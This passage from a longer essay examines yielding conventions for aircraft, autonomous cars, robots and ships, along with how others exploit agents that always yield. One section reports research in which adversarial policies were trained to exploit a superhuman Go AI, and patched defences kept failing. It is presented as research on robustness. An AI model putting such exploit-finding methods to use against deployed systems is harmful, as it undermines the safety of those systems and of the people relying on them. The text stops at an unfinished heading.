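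If both aircraft are flying level at almost the same altitude, ACAS X may delay its advisory until it is clearer whether the intruder will pass above or below, because an early choice could send the aircraft in the direction the intruder is about to take. Waiting becomes less useful as time runs out, as it did for A. Once neither a climb nor a descent can prevent the collision, the simplified policy that Katz and colleagues use as an illustration issues no advisory.

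### A counterpart that ignores coordination

ACAS X must operate alongside TCAS for many years, so it uses the same coordination messages. The aircraft with the lower address still chooses first. On the other aircraft, ACAS X then adds a large penalty to any manoeuvre that the message forbids. Katz and colleagues describe no separate procedure for a counterpart that agrees to a manoeuvre and then does the opposite. The outcome should depend on which aircraft had priority.

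Suppose A chose its manoeuvre first and B's pilot does the opposite of what B's system advised. A's table registers that B is moving the wrong way. No message from B restricts A, so A can reverse its manoeuvre if the benefit outweighs the drawbacks, then send B's system a new message. A can do this whether or not B's system notices the violation.

If B's system chose first, it may have selected a climb and sent a message forbidding A to climb, only for B's pilot to descend. A's table may now favour a climb, but the penalty for breaking coordination counts against it. If that penalty is as large as the penalty for a collision, no reduction in risk can justify the climb. A must then keep descending until B's system changes its plan and withdraws the message, so the aircraft without priority would still depend on the violator's equipment, as under CP112E.

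This follows from the published description and may not cover every rule in the finished system. The penalty is justified because, if both systems could abandon the agreement whenever their own tables favoured it, they might reverse at the same moment and conflict again, like the two people in the hallway. Letting only one system change the plan prevents this, but the other then has to wait for a message.

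### What the mathematical proofs establish

Earlier proofs about ACAS X assumed that the intruder would fly in a straight line at a constant speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treat the encounter as a game between two independent players. The intruder may help, do nothing or interfere, perhaps because its pilot is confused. They ask whether A has a winning strategy, one that prevents a near mid-air collision whatever B does within certain physical limits.

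The proof starts with a B that doesn't manoeuvre. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and A receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If A accelerates at a quarter of gravity, it reaches that speed in about 3.1 seconds and has then gained about 39 feet. Its height after t seconds, once it has reached the advised speed, is

25t − 39 feet.

Aircraft A needs to be more than 100 feet above aircraft B before they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. A reaches that height after about 5.6 seconds, so an advisory isn't provably safe if it leaves less time than that after the pilot's reaction time. A safe region is a set of starting conditions from which the minimum permitted response always avoids the danger.

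B may then accelerate up or down by any amount up to a limit c, and may change its mind as often as it likes. A chooses its acceleration without knowing B's. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the same safe region still works, measured relative to B, if A accelerates at

a + c,

where a is the minimum acceleration that the advisory requires. Whatever B does, A then pulls away from it at least as quickly as it would from an aircraft that wasn't manoeuvring. Once A has reached the advised speed relative to B, it keeps accelerating at c in case B is still trying to catch up.

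With this strategy, A doesn't need to detect a violation or rely on cooperation from B's equipment. Like the stand-on ship's turn to starboard under Rule 17, it is safe whether or not the other party complies. But A must manoeuvre much harder. If B can accelerate at a quarter of gravity, A must be able to accelerate at half of gravity, twice what is expected of a pilot following an ordinary advisory. If B kept accelerating in A's direction for ten seconds, its vertical speed would change by about 4,800 feet per minute, and A would have to match this. The strongest advisories call for only 2,500 feet per minute. If B is more agile than A, the strategy can't guarantee safety.

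Cleaveland and colleagues also analyse an intruder that changes its horizontal approach, and encounters in which a later advisory replaces the first. The second extension matters for reversals because an advisory that wouldn't be safe indefinitely can be acceptable if a safe advisory can still follow it.

The theorems apply to these models, not to the ACAS X table. Checking the table directly would involve at least half a trillion cases, which the researchers consider infeasible. An engineer can instead check whether a particular advisory keeps the aircraft inside a safe region. If it does, and the aircraft can accelerate as the proof requires, the pilot can avoid the collision even if the other pilot does the opposite of what the two systems agreed.

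## How others exploit agents that always follow the rule

A pedestrian who steps in front of a car that always stops saves several seconds, and takes little risk once sure that the car will stop. An airline pilot, by contrast, gains nothing by climbing when the plan calls for a descent. In the game of Chicken, if A always yields, B does best by driving on, as the cyclist does in Michieli and Badia's model. B can exploit A without having met A before, as long as A's policy is common knowledge.

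A robot that stops for every obstacle may make little or no progress among people, because they quickly learn that they can push in front of it. Soni and Fox (2026) call this the freezing robot problem in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*.

How badly the robot freezes depends on how many people it meets. Suppose a car needs six clear seconds to get over a crossing, and pedestrians arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second. If every pedestrian goes first, the car's average wait is

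(e^(6λ) − 1)/λ − 6 seconds.

If half the pedestrians let the car go, only the other half count towards λ.

| Average time between pedestrians | Average wait if all go first | Average wait if half let the car go |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| 2 seconds | 32 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 1 second | 6.6 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 0.67 seconds | 90 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Always yielding barely delays the car on a quiet street. But the wait grows exponentially as pedestrian traffic increases, and in a crowd the car may in practice never move. At one pedestrian per second, persuading half of them to give way cuts the wait by more than 90 percent.

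### Learning to beat a fixed policy

Pushing in front of a car that always stops is an obvious exploit, but a fixed policy can also have weaknesses that its designers haven't noticed. An opponent can find them by training against it. Researchers call a policy trained this way an adversarial policy. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that Gleave and others studied such policies in simulated robotics in 2020, where the adversary could often win just by causing small changes in the victim's actions.

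Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and let it query KataGo's neural network to predict the replies to its moves. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo when KataGo played without looking ahead.

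The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and repeated the attack. The new adversary lured KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. It beat the patched program in 95.7 percent of games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to be much stronger than the best human players. Both adversaries win by exploiting KataGo's particular mistakes, and are otherwise so bad at Go that they lose to amateurs.

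Later defences mostly stopped the attacks that their designers already knew about. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary, but further training brought the adversary's win rate back up to 92 percent, using 8 percent of the computing power spent on the defence.
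- The researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker beat it in 81 percent of games after using less than 5 percent as much computing power, although this attack worked less well when the defender searched further ahead.
- They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network. The ring attack beat that one too.

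*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar limit in settings with several agents. A defence based on retraining worked when a single victim faced a single attacker that the defender already knew, but failed when the attackers retrained and their number changed.

For A, this means that fixing each exploit as it appears is worthwhile but doesn't show that the next exploit will fail. The comparison with Go is limited, though, because an attacker at Go can easily practise against a copy of the victim and gains whatever the victim loses. A pedestrian has no copy of A's software and doesn't want to cause a crash, so many of the weaknesses an adversarial policy could find would be useless to someone who only wants to cross the road.

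### Making the car's response uncertain

A can remove the obvious exploit by sometimes refusing to yield. Sequential Chicken, a model that Charles Fox and colleagues introduced in 2018, calculates how often it should refuse at each distance. It works as follows:

1. The model divides each party's path into squares, numbered down to zero at the point where the paths cross. The vehicle is y squares away and the pedestrian x.
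2. On each turn, both choose at the same moment between SLOW, which is one square, and FAST, which is two. Neither can stop, swerve or communicate except through speed.
3. If both are on square 0 or 1 at the same time, they crash, and each pays a crash cost. The crash zone is two squares long so that a fast player can't jump over it.
4. The model measures every cost in seconds, so it compares a crash directly with a delay.

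Each turn is a small game whose payoffs are the values of the positions it leads to. If v(y, x) stands for the pair of expected payoffs from a position, then v(y, x) is the equilibrium value of this matrix:

| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle SLOW** | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| **Vehicle FAST** | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

The players always move forward, so every sequence ends in a crash or a safe crossing. A computer can therefore work backwards from those endings.

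Suppose a turn lasts one second, so going slow for a turn delays a player by half a second, and each player loses 3 seconds in a crash. Both players are three squares away. If both go fast, they land on square 1 together and crash. If both go slow, they land on square 2, from which every combination of moves leads to a crash. They are safe only if exactly one slows down. If the other player slows with probability q, a player loses an average of 0.5 + 3q seconds by going slow and 3(1 − q) seconds by going fast. These losses are equal when q is about 42 percent. In equilibrium, each player slows with that probability, because otherwise the other could gain by always choosing one speed.

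Repeating the calculation further back gives these probabilities:

| Squares from the crossing point | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of slowing on this turn | 10% | 17% | 26% | 37% | 42% |

At even distances the probability also rises, but the coarse grid shifts the figures. A player who is far away can risk going fast, since the other still has several chances to yield. As the players get closer, fewer chances remain, and each becomes more willing to slow down and accept the delay. Once only one slows down, the tie is broken and the other crosses first.

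When the vehicle in this example plays the equilibrium strategy from nine squares away, each player loses 0.67 seconds on average, counting the risk of a crash. If the vehicle always gave way, it would lose 0.5 seconds and the pedestrian would lose nothing. In a single meeting, both therefore do better on average if the vehicle yields. The argument for the threat depends on crowds, where one pedestrian after another would otherwise push in. The model has only one pedestrian, so it doesn't cover this case.

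Crashes can still happen even if both players would accept any delay to avoid one. They can't stop, and no rule determines which of them should slow down, so each has to guess. The same recursion then gives one crash in every 34 ties that start nine squares away, and one in every 6,765 that start twenty squares away. A real vehicle would need to be able to brake as a last resort, but pedestrians who knew that it would brake would have less reason to believe the threat.

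### The experiment with a real vehicle

In earlier tests, people played Sequential Chicken as a board game, on foot and in virtual reality. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) describes how Camara and colleagues fitted the model to laboratory experiments by adjusting a single parameter. Soni and Fox were the first to test the model with people and a real autonomous vehicle.

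Their vehicle carried only the experimenter, who had to hold down a switch to keep it moving. Its top speed was 0.2 metres per second. To match this, participants had to put one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to between a quarter and a third of normal walking speed. When the vehicle's software predicted that the vehicle and the participant would reach the crossing point at about the same time, it played Sequential Chicken, choosing every half second between full and half speed.

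The 27 participants made 20 crossings each. Of 5,773 recorded observations, 572 involved a conflict of this kind. The pedestrian went first in 57 percent of them and the vehicle in 43 percent. Hardly any pedestrians had yielded by the time they were 4 metres from the crossing point, and nearly all had yielded by the time they reached it, which closely matches the model's predicted curve. The fit was poor within the last metre, where the model predicts that about half the remaining pedestrians will yield at each step, but nearly all of them did. Few pedestrians got that close without yielding.

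The crash penalty that best fitted the participants' behaviour was only 3 seconds of lost time. Nobody would accept being hit by a car to save 3 seconds, so the figure can't represent a real collision. At 0.2 metres per second a collision would have been a gentle bump, and participants knew that the experimenter could stop the vehicle. The model also assigns the same penalty to a collision and to the discomfort of having a vehicle come very close, so the fit can't separate the two. Soni and Fox suggest that this discomfort could serve as the threat in place of a collision. The vehicle used a crash penalty of 100 seconds, so it and the participants were playing games with different payoffs.

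The experimenter used the switch to make three emergency stops. The participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would not have walked so aggressively without this safeguard. Three stops in 540 crossings are too few to estimate how common such behaviour is, but they show that a threat not to yield is weak when a brake will prevent the collision. These participants had correctly worked out that the vehicle would never be allowed to hit them.

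The 57 percent figure is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter adjusted the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to produce as many close contests as possible. The vehicle started closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if the vehicle had. The results support the model as a description of when people yield, but they don't measure how much exploitation the threat prevents, because Soni and Fox didn't test a vehicle that always gave way.

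### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A different approach is to define what a careful driver owes to others and prove that a car meets that standard. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call their version Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, as a mathematical reading of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. It has five rules:

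1. Stay far enough back to avoid hitting the car in front.
2. Leave other drivers enough room to react when moving into their lane.
3. Treat right of way as something that is "given, not taken".
4. Take extra care where the view is restricted.
5. Avoid an accident whenever that is possible without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance. For a car travelling at speed v₁ behind another at speed v₂, it is

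v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the braking it can be relied on to apply afterwards, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance in the worst case, and the last is the distance that the front car covers while it stops.

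*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B. If both cars travel at 10 metres per second, the rear car has to stay at least 10.9 metres behind. If the car in front is standing still, the distance is 17.1 metres.

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may accelerate by no more than a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which does this never hits the one in front. The car starts from a safe gap. When the gap becomes unsafe, the minimum distance leaves just enough room for the proper response, so the car either returns to a safe gap or stops without a collision. The same argument applies the next time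 the gap becomes unsafe. With similar definitions for sideways movement and for junctions, there are no collisions if every car responds properly.

The proof holds only if the other cars behave as it assumes. It fails if the front car brakes harder than B or reverses into the car behind. No rule can help A if, for example, other cars box it in on a motorway and then close in from every side. Hasuo describes RSS as a contract in which each driver may assume that the others will follow the rules and must follow them too. Planning for the worst in everything would be safer but impractical. If B were infinite, for instance, every car would have to treat the one in front as if it could stop dead.

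The third rule distinguishes RSS from a threat. Suppose A has a green light and another car is stuck in the junction after its light turned red. A has priority but must still brake if it has enough room. A must also brake for a pedestrian who crosses on red if it can still stop. If the pedestrian steps out too late for that, A isn't responsible for the collision, so it can drive past people on the pavement at normal speed. Under the fifth rule, if another driver fails to respond properly, A must take evasive action when it can do so without endangering anyone else. This resembles the stand-on ship's duty under Rule 17.

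### What the safety guarantee leaves open

RSS assigns responsibility for collisions, but a successful exploit usually causes no collision. With the values above, a pedestrian who steps out on red 20 metres in front of A can rely on it to stop, because A needs only 17.1 metres. A loses almost four seconds by braking and accelerating again, plus the time it stands still. The pedestrian has broken the traffic rules, but the only response RSS gives A is to stop.

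Drivers can exploit the gaps between cars in the same way. At 30 metres per second, A must leave about 70 metres in front, which is enough room for another car. If a car 5 metres long cuts into the middle, A has to drop back by about another 37 metres. That delays A by only about 1.2 seconds, so an occasional cut-in hardly matters, but in dense traffic cars can keep cutting in for as long as A keeps reopening the gap. Raising B to allow for harder braking would make A safer, but it would also make the gap larger and more inviting to other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others.

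Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, found further gaps by translating some of the rules into a formal logic of obligation. If nobody may take the right of way and nobody has to give it, traffic stops, so they add an obligation on the group as a whole to let somebody go. They also show that RSS lets a car contribute to an accident between two others. A driver who brakes repeatedly may cause the car behind to do the same until a third car hits the second. The first driver has done nothing wrong under RSS, because each driver has to consider only their own possible collisions with each of the others. A hostile driver could use this freedom to harass A while obeying every formula.

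RSS still allows assertive driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that a careful car should never affect anyone else, because a car that waited for a perfect gap would block traffic and confuse other drivers. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas represent this as a permission to drive assertively. A may start to change lanes before the driver alongside has made room, as long as that driver can still respond safely. A can therefore pressure other drivers, but only in ways that don't depend on their fear of a crash.

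### May a machine threaten a small risk of harm?

Sequential Chicken and RSS conflict when a collision is near and the car could still stop. In the game, the vehicle must sometimes keep going at full speed to make its threat credible, but the fifth rule of RSS requires it to brake. By that standard, a car that could have stopped but chose at random not to would share responsibility for the crash, even if the pedestrian had no right to be there. The crash would also be hard to defend as an accident, because the designer would have programmed that choice in advance.

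The argument for allowing some risk is that all driving imposes it. Suppose a threat saves five seconds per conflict and seriously injures one person in every billion conflicts. A fleet with a million conflicts a day would seriously injure someone about once every 2.7 years and save 158 years of waiting in that time. Societies accept similar trade-offs when they set speed limits above walking pace, and human drivers already rely on pedestrians' fear of being hit.

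One objection is that a speed limit creates risk as a side effect, whereas here the car gets its way by creating risk. Its passengers save time while people outside bear the danger. Soni and Fox note that when players in the model differ in strength, the stronger one yields less often and wins more, so an unmodified version would favour the car because it can do more damage.

A more practical objection is that a threat can deter only somebody who has noticed the car, understands the threat and can stop. A child running after a ball, a person with impaired sight or somebody looking at a phone would face the same risk without being deterred. A usually can't tell these people from an exploiter in the second or two available. Even a very small probability of not braking would therefore also endanger people who weren't exploiting anything, and this seems a stronger reason against it than the average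 number of injuries.

That leaves A with threats of delay or discomfort. It can hold its speed until the last point at which it can stop gently, so that fewer people are tempted to step out. In a crowd, it can creep forward slowly enough to stop almost at once, relying on people's dislike of being close to a moving vehicle. Determined exploiters will still get past, but the first table suggests that A doesn't need to stop them all, as long as a fair share of pedestrians would rather let a slowly advancing car through than squeeze in front of it.

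### Exploitation of a robotaxi fleet

A robotaxi company faces this problem with many cars at once. Its cars run the same software, and people can recognise them by their markings and sensors. A pedestrian who has pushed in front of one therefore has a good idea of how the others will react, which isn't true with human drivers. A fleet resembles the frozen copy of KataGo in this respect, but the company can watch for exploits across all its cars and update their software together.

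Before making the cars more assertive, the company would need to measure how much exploitation there is. It could send out cars with the same software, some with the usual markings and some that look like ordinary cars with drivers, and compare how often people without priority cut in front of each kind. Counting everyone who crosses in front of the marked cars would overstate exploitation, since many of them have priority and others would have crossed in front of any car. If people without priority cut in during 8 percent of encounters with the marked cars and 5 percent of encounters with the others, the difference is a rough measure of exploitation. The company would need about 1,050 encounters with each kind of car to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

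Even a clear difference in how people cross in front of robotaxis and human drivers would not by itself show exploitation. Some people may cross sooner in front of a robotaxi because they trust it to see them, and would do the same with a human driver who had waved them on. If they have priority, the convention is supposed to produce that trust. If a more assertive driving setting discouraged them from crossing, it would weaken the convention it was meant to defend.

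### Deliberate violations at sea

Ships can also exploit other ships' duty to avoid a collision. An international tribunal found that Chinese vessels had endangered others by breaking the collision regulations, in a case the Philippines began in January 2013 under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. According to the registry's case page, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration*, five arbitrators issued the final award on 12 July 2016. China appointed no representative and said throughout that it did not accept the arbitration.

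In paragraph 1203 of the award, the tribunal found that Chinese law-enforcement ships operating near Philippine vessels had "created serious risk of collision and danger to Philippine ships and personnel". It concluded that China had breached both the COLREGs and Article 94 of the Convention, which sets out a state's duties towards ships under its flag. Raul Pedrozo, a professor at the US Naval War College, quotes the finding in Small Wars Journal's *Demystifying China’s Gray Zone Aggression* (2025) and says the conduct included blocking manoeuvres. China calls the award "null and void".

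Blocking works because the blocking ship can count on a law-abiding crew to turn away. Rule 17 eventually requires even a ship with priority to manoeuvre to avoid a collision. The crew is in the same position as the car that always stops, but the blocking ship wants to control the water, not just to get past, and gains more each time the other crew gives way.

A violator can also reduce its losses from a crash. Pedrozo reports that a Chinese maritime militia, which is separate from the law-enforcement fleet, operates more than 80 ships with reinforced hulls built for ramming. In the Chicken matrix at the start, a crash had a payoff of −1000 for B, so B had to be 99.8 percent sure that A would yield. If a stronger hull raises that payoff to −5, B needs to be only 67 percent sure. A's losses haven't changed, so A has as much reason to give way as before.

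The award didn't end such encounters. In May 2025, according to Pedrozo, a Chinese coast guard ship twice sideswiped a Philippine research vessel near Sandy Cay. China said the Philippine ship had entered its waters illegally and caused the collision by approaching dangerously. Pedrozo is arguing for a firmer response to China, and the article's list of incidents isn't a neutral sample. But the opposing accounts show how an exploiter can present a violation as enforcing its own rule, which makes it harder for outsiders to agree on who broke the convention.

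Pedrozo argues that China avoids a military response by keeping its conduct below the level that most states would treat as an armed attack. He proposes that states treat the most harmful cases of ramming and water-cannon use as grounds for proportionate force in self-defence. That would make violations riskier for China, but he acknowledges that China might retaliate with overwhelming force, so a state that used force could lose more than it would have by giving way.

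## Punishing, forgiving and returning to the convention in repeated encounters

If two parties will meet again, the one that gave way to a violator may be able to take back what the violator gained. A violator that expects this has less reason to break the convention.

### How later meetings can deter a violation

Suppose A and B are delivery robots that often meet at the narrow passage. Their convention gives priority to whichever arrives first, and each arrives first half the time. With the Chicken payoffs used at the start, the robot that goes gets 1 and the one that yields gets −1, so each averages 0 per meeting.

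If B drives on when it should yield, and A gives way to avoid a crash, B gets 1 instead of −1. A can respond by claiming priority at every later meeting. B then gets −1 each time instead of an average of 0, so two such meetings cancel its gain. If δ is the probability that another meeting follows the present one, the expected number of further meetings is δ/(1 − δ). This number exceeds two, and the threat deters B, if δ is above two thirds.

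Game theorists call general results of this kind folk theorems. If the players care enough about the future, an equilibrium of the repeated game can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure against the most hostile play by the others. A's rule is a trigger strategy, meaning that A cooperates until it observes a specified violation and then punishes. But a folk theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) point out in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* that repeating an equilibrium of the single game is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so A giving way to B for ever could be an equilibrium too.

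A's threat also has to be believable. If B knows that A will always brake, B can ignore the threat and gain by driving on at any single meeting. A then needs a punishment that doesn't rely on fear of a crash, and only the later meetings can deter B.

Researchers usually study this temptation with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players know which round is the last, nothing deters them from defecting in it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

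### Trigger strategies when observations are noisy

A strict trigger strategy works badly if A sometimes mistakes compliance for a violation. Suppose a compliant B appears to violate the convention in 5 percent of rounds, independently each time. If A stops cooperating for good at the first apparent violation, it will do so wrongly after 20 rounds on average. Robots that meet 50 times a day would fall out before the first day was over. A more patient trigger lasts longer but gives B more room to cheat:

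| A stops cooperating after | Average time until it wrongly punishes a compliant B | How often B can violate if it keeps count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 violation | 20 rounds | Never |
| 2 violations in a row | 420 rounds | Every other round |
| 3 violations in a row | 8,420 rounds | 2 rounds in 3 |
| 5 violations in a block of 20 rounds | About 7,800 rounds | 4 rounds in 20 |

The last column does not account for errors, which also make cheating riskier. If B violates every other round, A will eventually mistake a compliant round for a violation and see two violations in a row. This takes 40 rounds on average, compared with 420 if B always complies.

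The strategy in the last row reviews a longer record. It is about as slow to trigger against a compliant B as the rule that waits for three violations in a row, but by the ninth round it detects a B that violates every other round. B can still commit the four allowed violations in every block. A can also use a sequential test as the trigger, an approach that *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) attributes to recent work by Capitaine and colleagues.

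### Tit-for-tat and its variants

Permanent punishment is harmful when a mistake triggers it, so many strategies punish only briefly. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. If both players use it and one defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another error interrupts the pattern. If errors are as likely to turn cooperation into defection as defection into cooperation, two such players will cooperate only half the time in the long run, however rare the errors are.

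Generous tit-for-tat sometimes forgives a defection. If each player forgives one defection in three, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. Too much generosity would encourage violations. Suppose B gains 10 seconds from a violation and loses 40 from each retaliation. A then has to retaliate against more than a quarter of B's violations to deter them, and it should choose at random which ones to forgive so that B can't predict which violations will go unpunished.

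Contrite tit-for-tat relies on the party that made the mistake to accept retaliation without answering it. If A drives on because of a software fault, it can detect its own violation and accept B's retaliation, and both cooperate again in the round after. This fails if A complied but B mistakenly saw a violation, because A will then treat B's retaliation as unprovoked.

A fourth strategy, "win-stay, lose-shift", cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After a mistake, both players defect once and then return to cooperation. But this requires a player to cooperate straight after both have defected, which Fudenberg and colleagues expected most people to find counterintuitive.

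### How people respond to possible mistakes

Fudenberg and colleagues tested what people do when they can't be sure that a defection was deliberate. Their 384 participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperated gave up 2 points and the partner gained between 3 and 8. After each round, there was a 7 in 8 chance that the pair would play another. In most sessions, the computer changed each action to its opposite with a known probability. Participants learned when it had changed their own action, but not when it had changed their partner's.

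In the sessions with the higher error rate, people cooperated in 32 percent of rounds when the gift was worth 3 points, too little for cooperation to be an equilibrium, and in 49 to 61 percent when it was worth more. At 8 points, the researchers also varied the error rate:

| Chance that the computer changes an action | Cooperation over all rounds | Cooperation right after the partner's first defection | Return to cooperation after starting to punish |
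|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were much slower to punish and more willing to return to cooperation when a defection might have been an error. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake. At the higher error rate, the lenient strategies did well, but people still cooperated less overall.

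The researchers estimated which of 20 strategies the participants were using. With the 8-point gift and the higher error rate, about 20 percent used tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and 7 percent used tit-for-tat. Another 23 percent always defected. They found no sign of strategies that track the overall share of the partner's defections, or of win-stay, lose-shift, even though win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium under these conditions.

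Tit-for-two-tats isn't an equilibrium, because a player facing it can profit by defecting every other round. No significant share of participants did this, so leniency may have worked partly because few people looked for this weakness. A system trained against a fixed lenient policy would probably find it, just as adversaries trained against KataGo found weaknesses in its play.

Errors can also make leniency harder to exploit. With the 8-point gift, a strategy that punishes permanently after two consecutive rounds with a defection is an equilibrium only when errors occur. A player can defect once without being punished if there are no errors, but if there are, an accidental defection in the next round would trigger permanent punishment.

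Camerer and colleagues reported a successful replication of the experiment in 2016. It is the only one listed in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, FORRT's entry on the study in an atlas of replications.

### When strangers can see each other's records

Two parties that meet only once can't punish each other later, but a record of past behaviour lets others punish on their behalf. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) study a large population whose members meet at random and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player sees a few of the partner's past actions against other people. A small fraction of players follow fixed strategies regardless of their payoffs.

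If members see at least two of a partner's past actions, cooperation can survive when everyone else cooperates with a partner who has no observed defections, defects against one who has two or more, and only sometimes defects against one who has exactly one. They sometimes tolerate a single defection because punishing it is also a defection, which goes on the punisher's own record. Punishing would damage the punisher's reputation too much to be worthwhile if everybody punished a single defection, and the penalty for defecting would be too small if nobody did. Heller and Mohlin show that this is essentially the only pattern that supports full cooperation if people base their actions only on the partner's record.

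The result requires that a player gain more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator. When the opposite is true, the only stable outcome is provably that everybody defects. Chicken isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma, but there too a player gains less by defecting against a defector, because two players who both drive on will crash. At the passage, a bad record should therefore make A more careful with B. A would have to punish B in some way other than driving on, such as refusing B favours.

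Heller and Mohlin also find that a record works better if it shows only how a person acted towards partners who were cooperating. Retaliation then doesn't count against anyone, and cooperation is possible in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Robots that share records of violations could apply this by leaving out any incident in which the other party broke the convention first.

### Stackelberg punishment

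A punishment usually harms the punisher too. For example, A can hold B up by stopping in the lane, but this also delays A. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) look for the punishment that harms the punisher least. Stackelberg punishment is named after the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to the policy that is best for it, given that the other player will respond in its own best interest.

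Let π be A's policy, M(π) B's best response to it, and V_A and V_B their expected payoffs. A Stackelberg punishment is the policy π that maximises

V_A(π, M(π)), subject to V_B(π, M(π)) ≤ θ.

The cap θ is the most that A will let B earn. With no cap, the result is the ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium. Lowering the cap makes the punishment harsher.

If the players take turns and the possible sequences of moves form a tree, an algorithm can find the answer efficiently by working backwards from the final moves. At each point in the tree, it records the best payoff A can get for each payoff B might receive. Simultaneous moves or random events make the problem NP-hard, so the method doesn't easily extend to real traffic.

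### The bridge experiment

Cooper and colleagues tried the idea in an online game. A participant and a simulated self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and the car that started closer had priority. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took. Each played 20 rounds and had priority in half of them.

For 18 control participants, the car was always cautious and backed off the bridge if the participant drove on. For 37 others, it drove the same way until the participant bullied it by forcing it back or blocking it when it had priority. In the next round, the car entered the bridge first and drove slowly, blocking the bridge for about 18 seconds to hold the participant's reward down to 2 cents.

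About 15 percent of each group never bullied the car. The others had the same experience until their first violation, so the researchers compared what they did afterwards:

| | Bullied the car only once | Bullied it again |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious car | 0 | 16 |
| Punishing car | 14 | 17 |

A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0016). Many of the 17 who bullied the punishing car again stopped after a few more rounds. Participants didn't seem to resent the punishment, since 85 percent of the group that faced the punishing car called its driving fair, compared with 91 percent of the control group. Only 32 percent of the control group called their own driving fair.

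The punishment was harsher than it needed to be to deter bullying. In the simplified game that the researchers used to compute the punishment, a driver earned about 12 cents by going first and about 10 by going second. Bullying gained the driver about 2 cents, while the punishment took 8 to 10 cents from the next reward. Capping that reward at 8 cents would still have made bullying unprofitable on average and would have delayed the car much less, but people might have taken longer to notice the punishment.

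Participants also had to understand the punishment. The car sounded its horn while a participant was bullying it, and throughout the punishment round. The researchers observed informally that without the horn, participants didn't understand why the car behaved as it did. The experiment can't separate the horn's effect from the delay's, but the horn plausibly helped people connect the slow round with what they had done in the previous one, and its silence signaled that the punishment was over.

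The car remembered only the previous round, so a participant who bullied it by mistake lost one round's pay and started afresh, without setting off a long run of retaliation. Deliberate bullying was still unprofitable. Somebody who alternated between bullying and accepting punishment would have averaged about 7 cents a round, compared with 11 for driving fairly.

A real car could rarely punish in this way, because it seldom meets the same driver twice. Punishing the next driver instead would affect somebody who had done nothing wrong, and blocking a road for 18 seconds also holds up everyone behind. The method suits delivery robots that share a building better, since they can recognise each other and meet many times a day.

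The cap limits how much B can gain but not how much A may harm B, so a policy that caused a collision could satisfy it. A's designer therefore has to remove dangerous manoeuvres from the available options before computing the punishment. Nobody could get hurt in the online game, and Cooper and colleagues leave for later work the question of how punishment should interact with a real car's safety systems.

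### Risking only what has been gained

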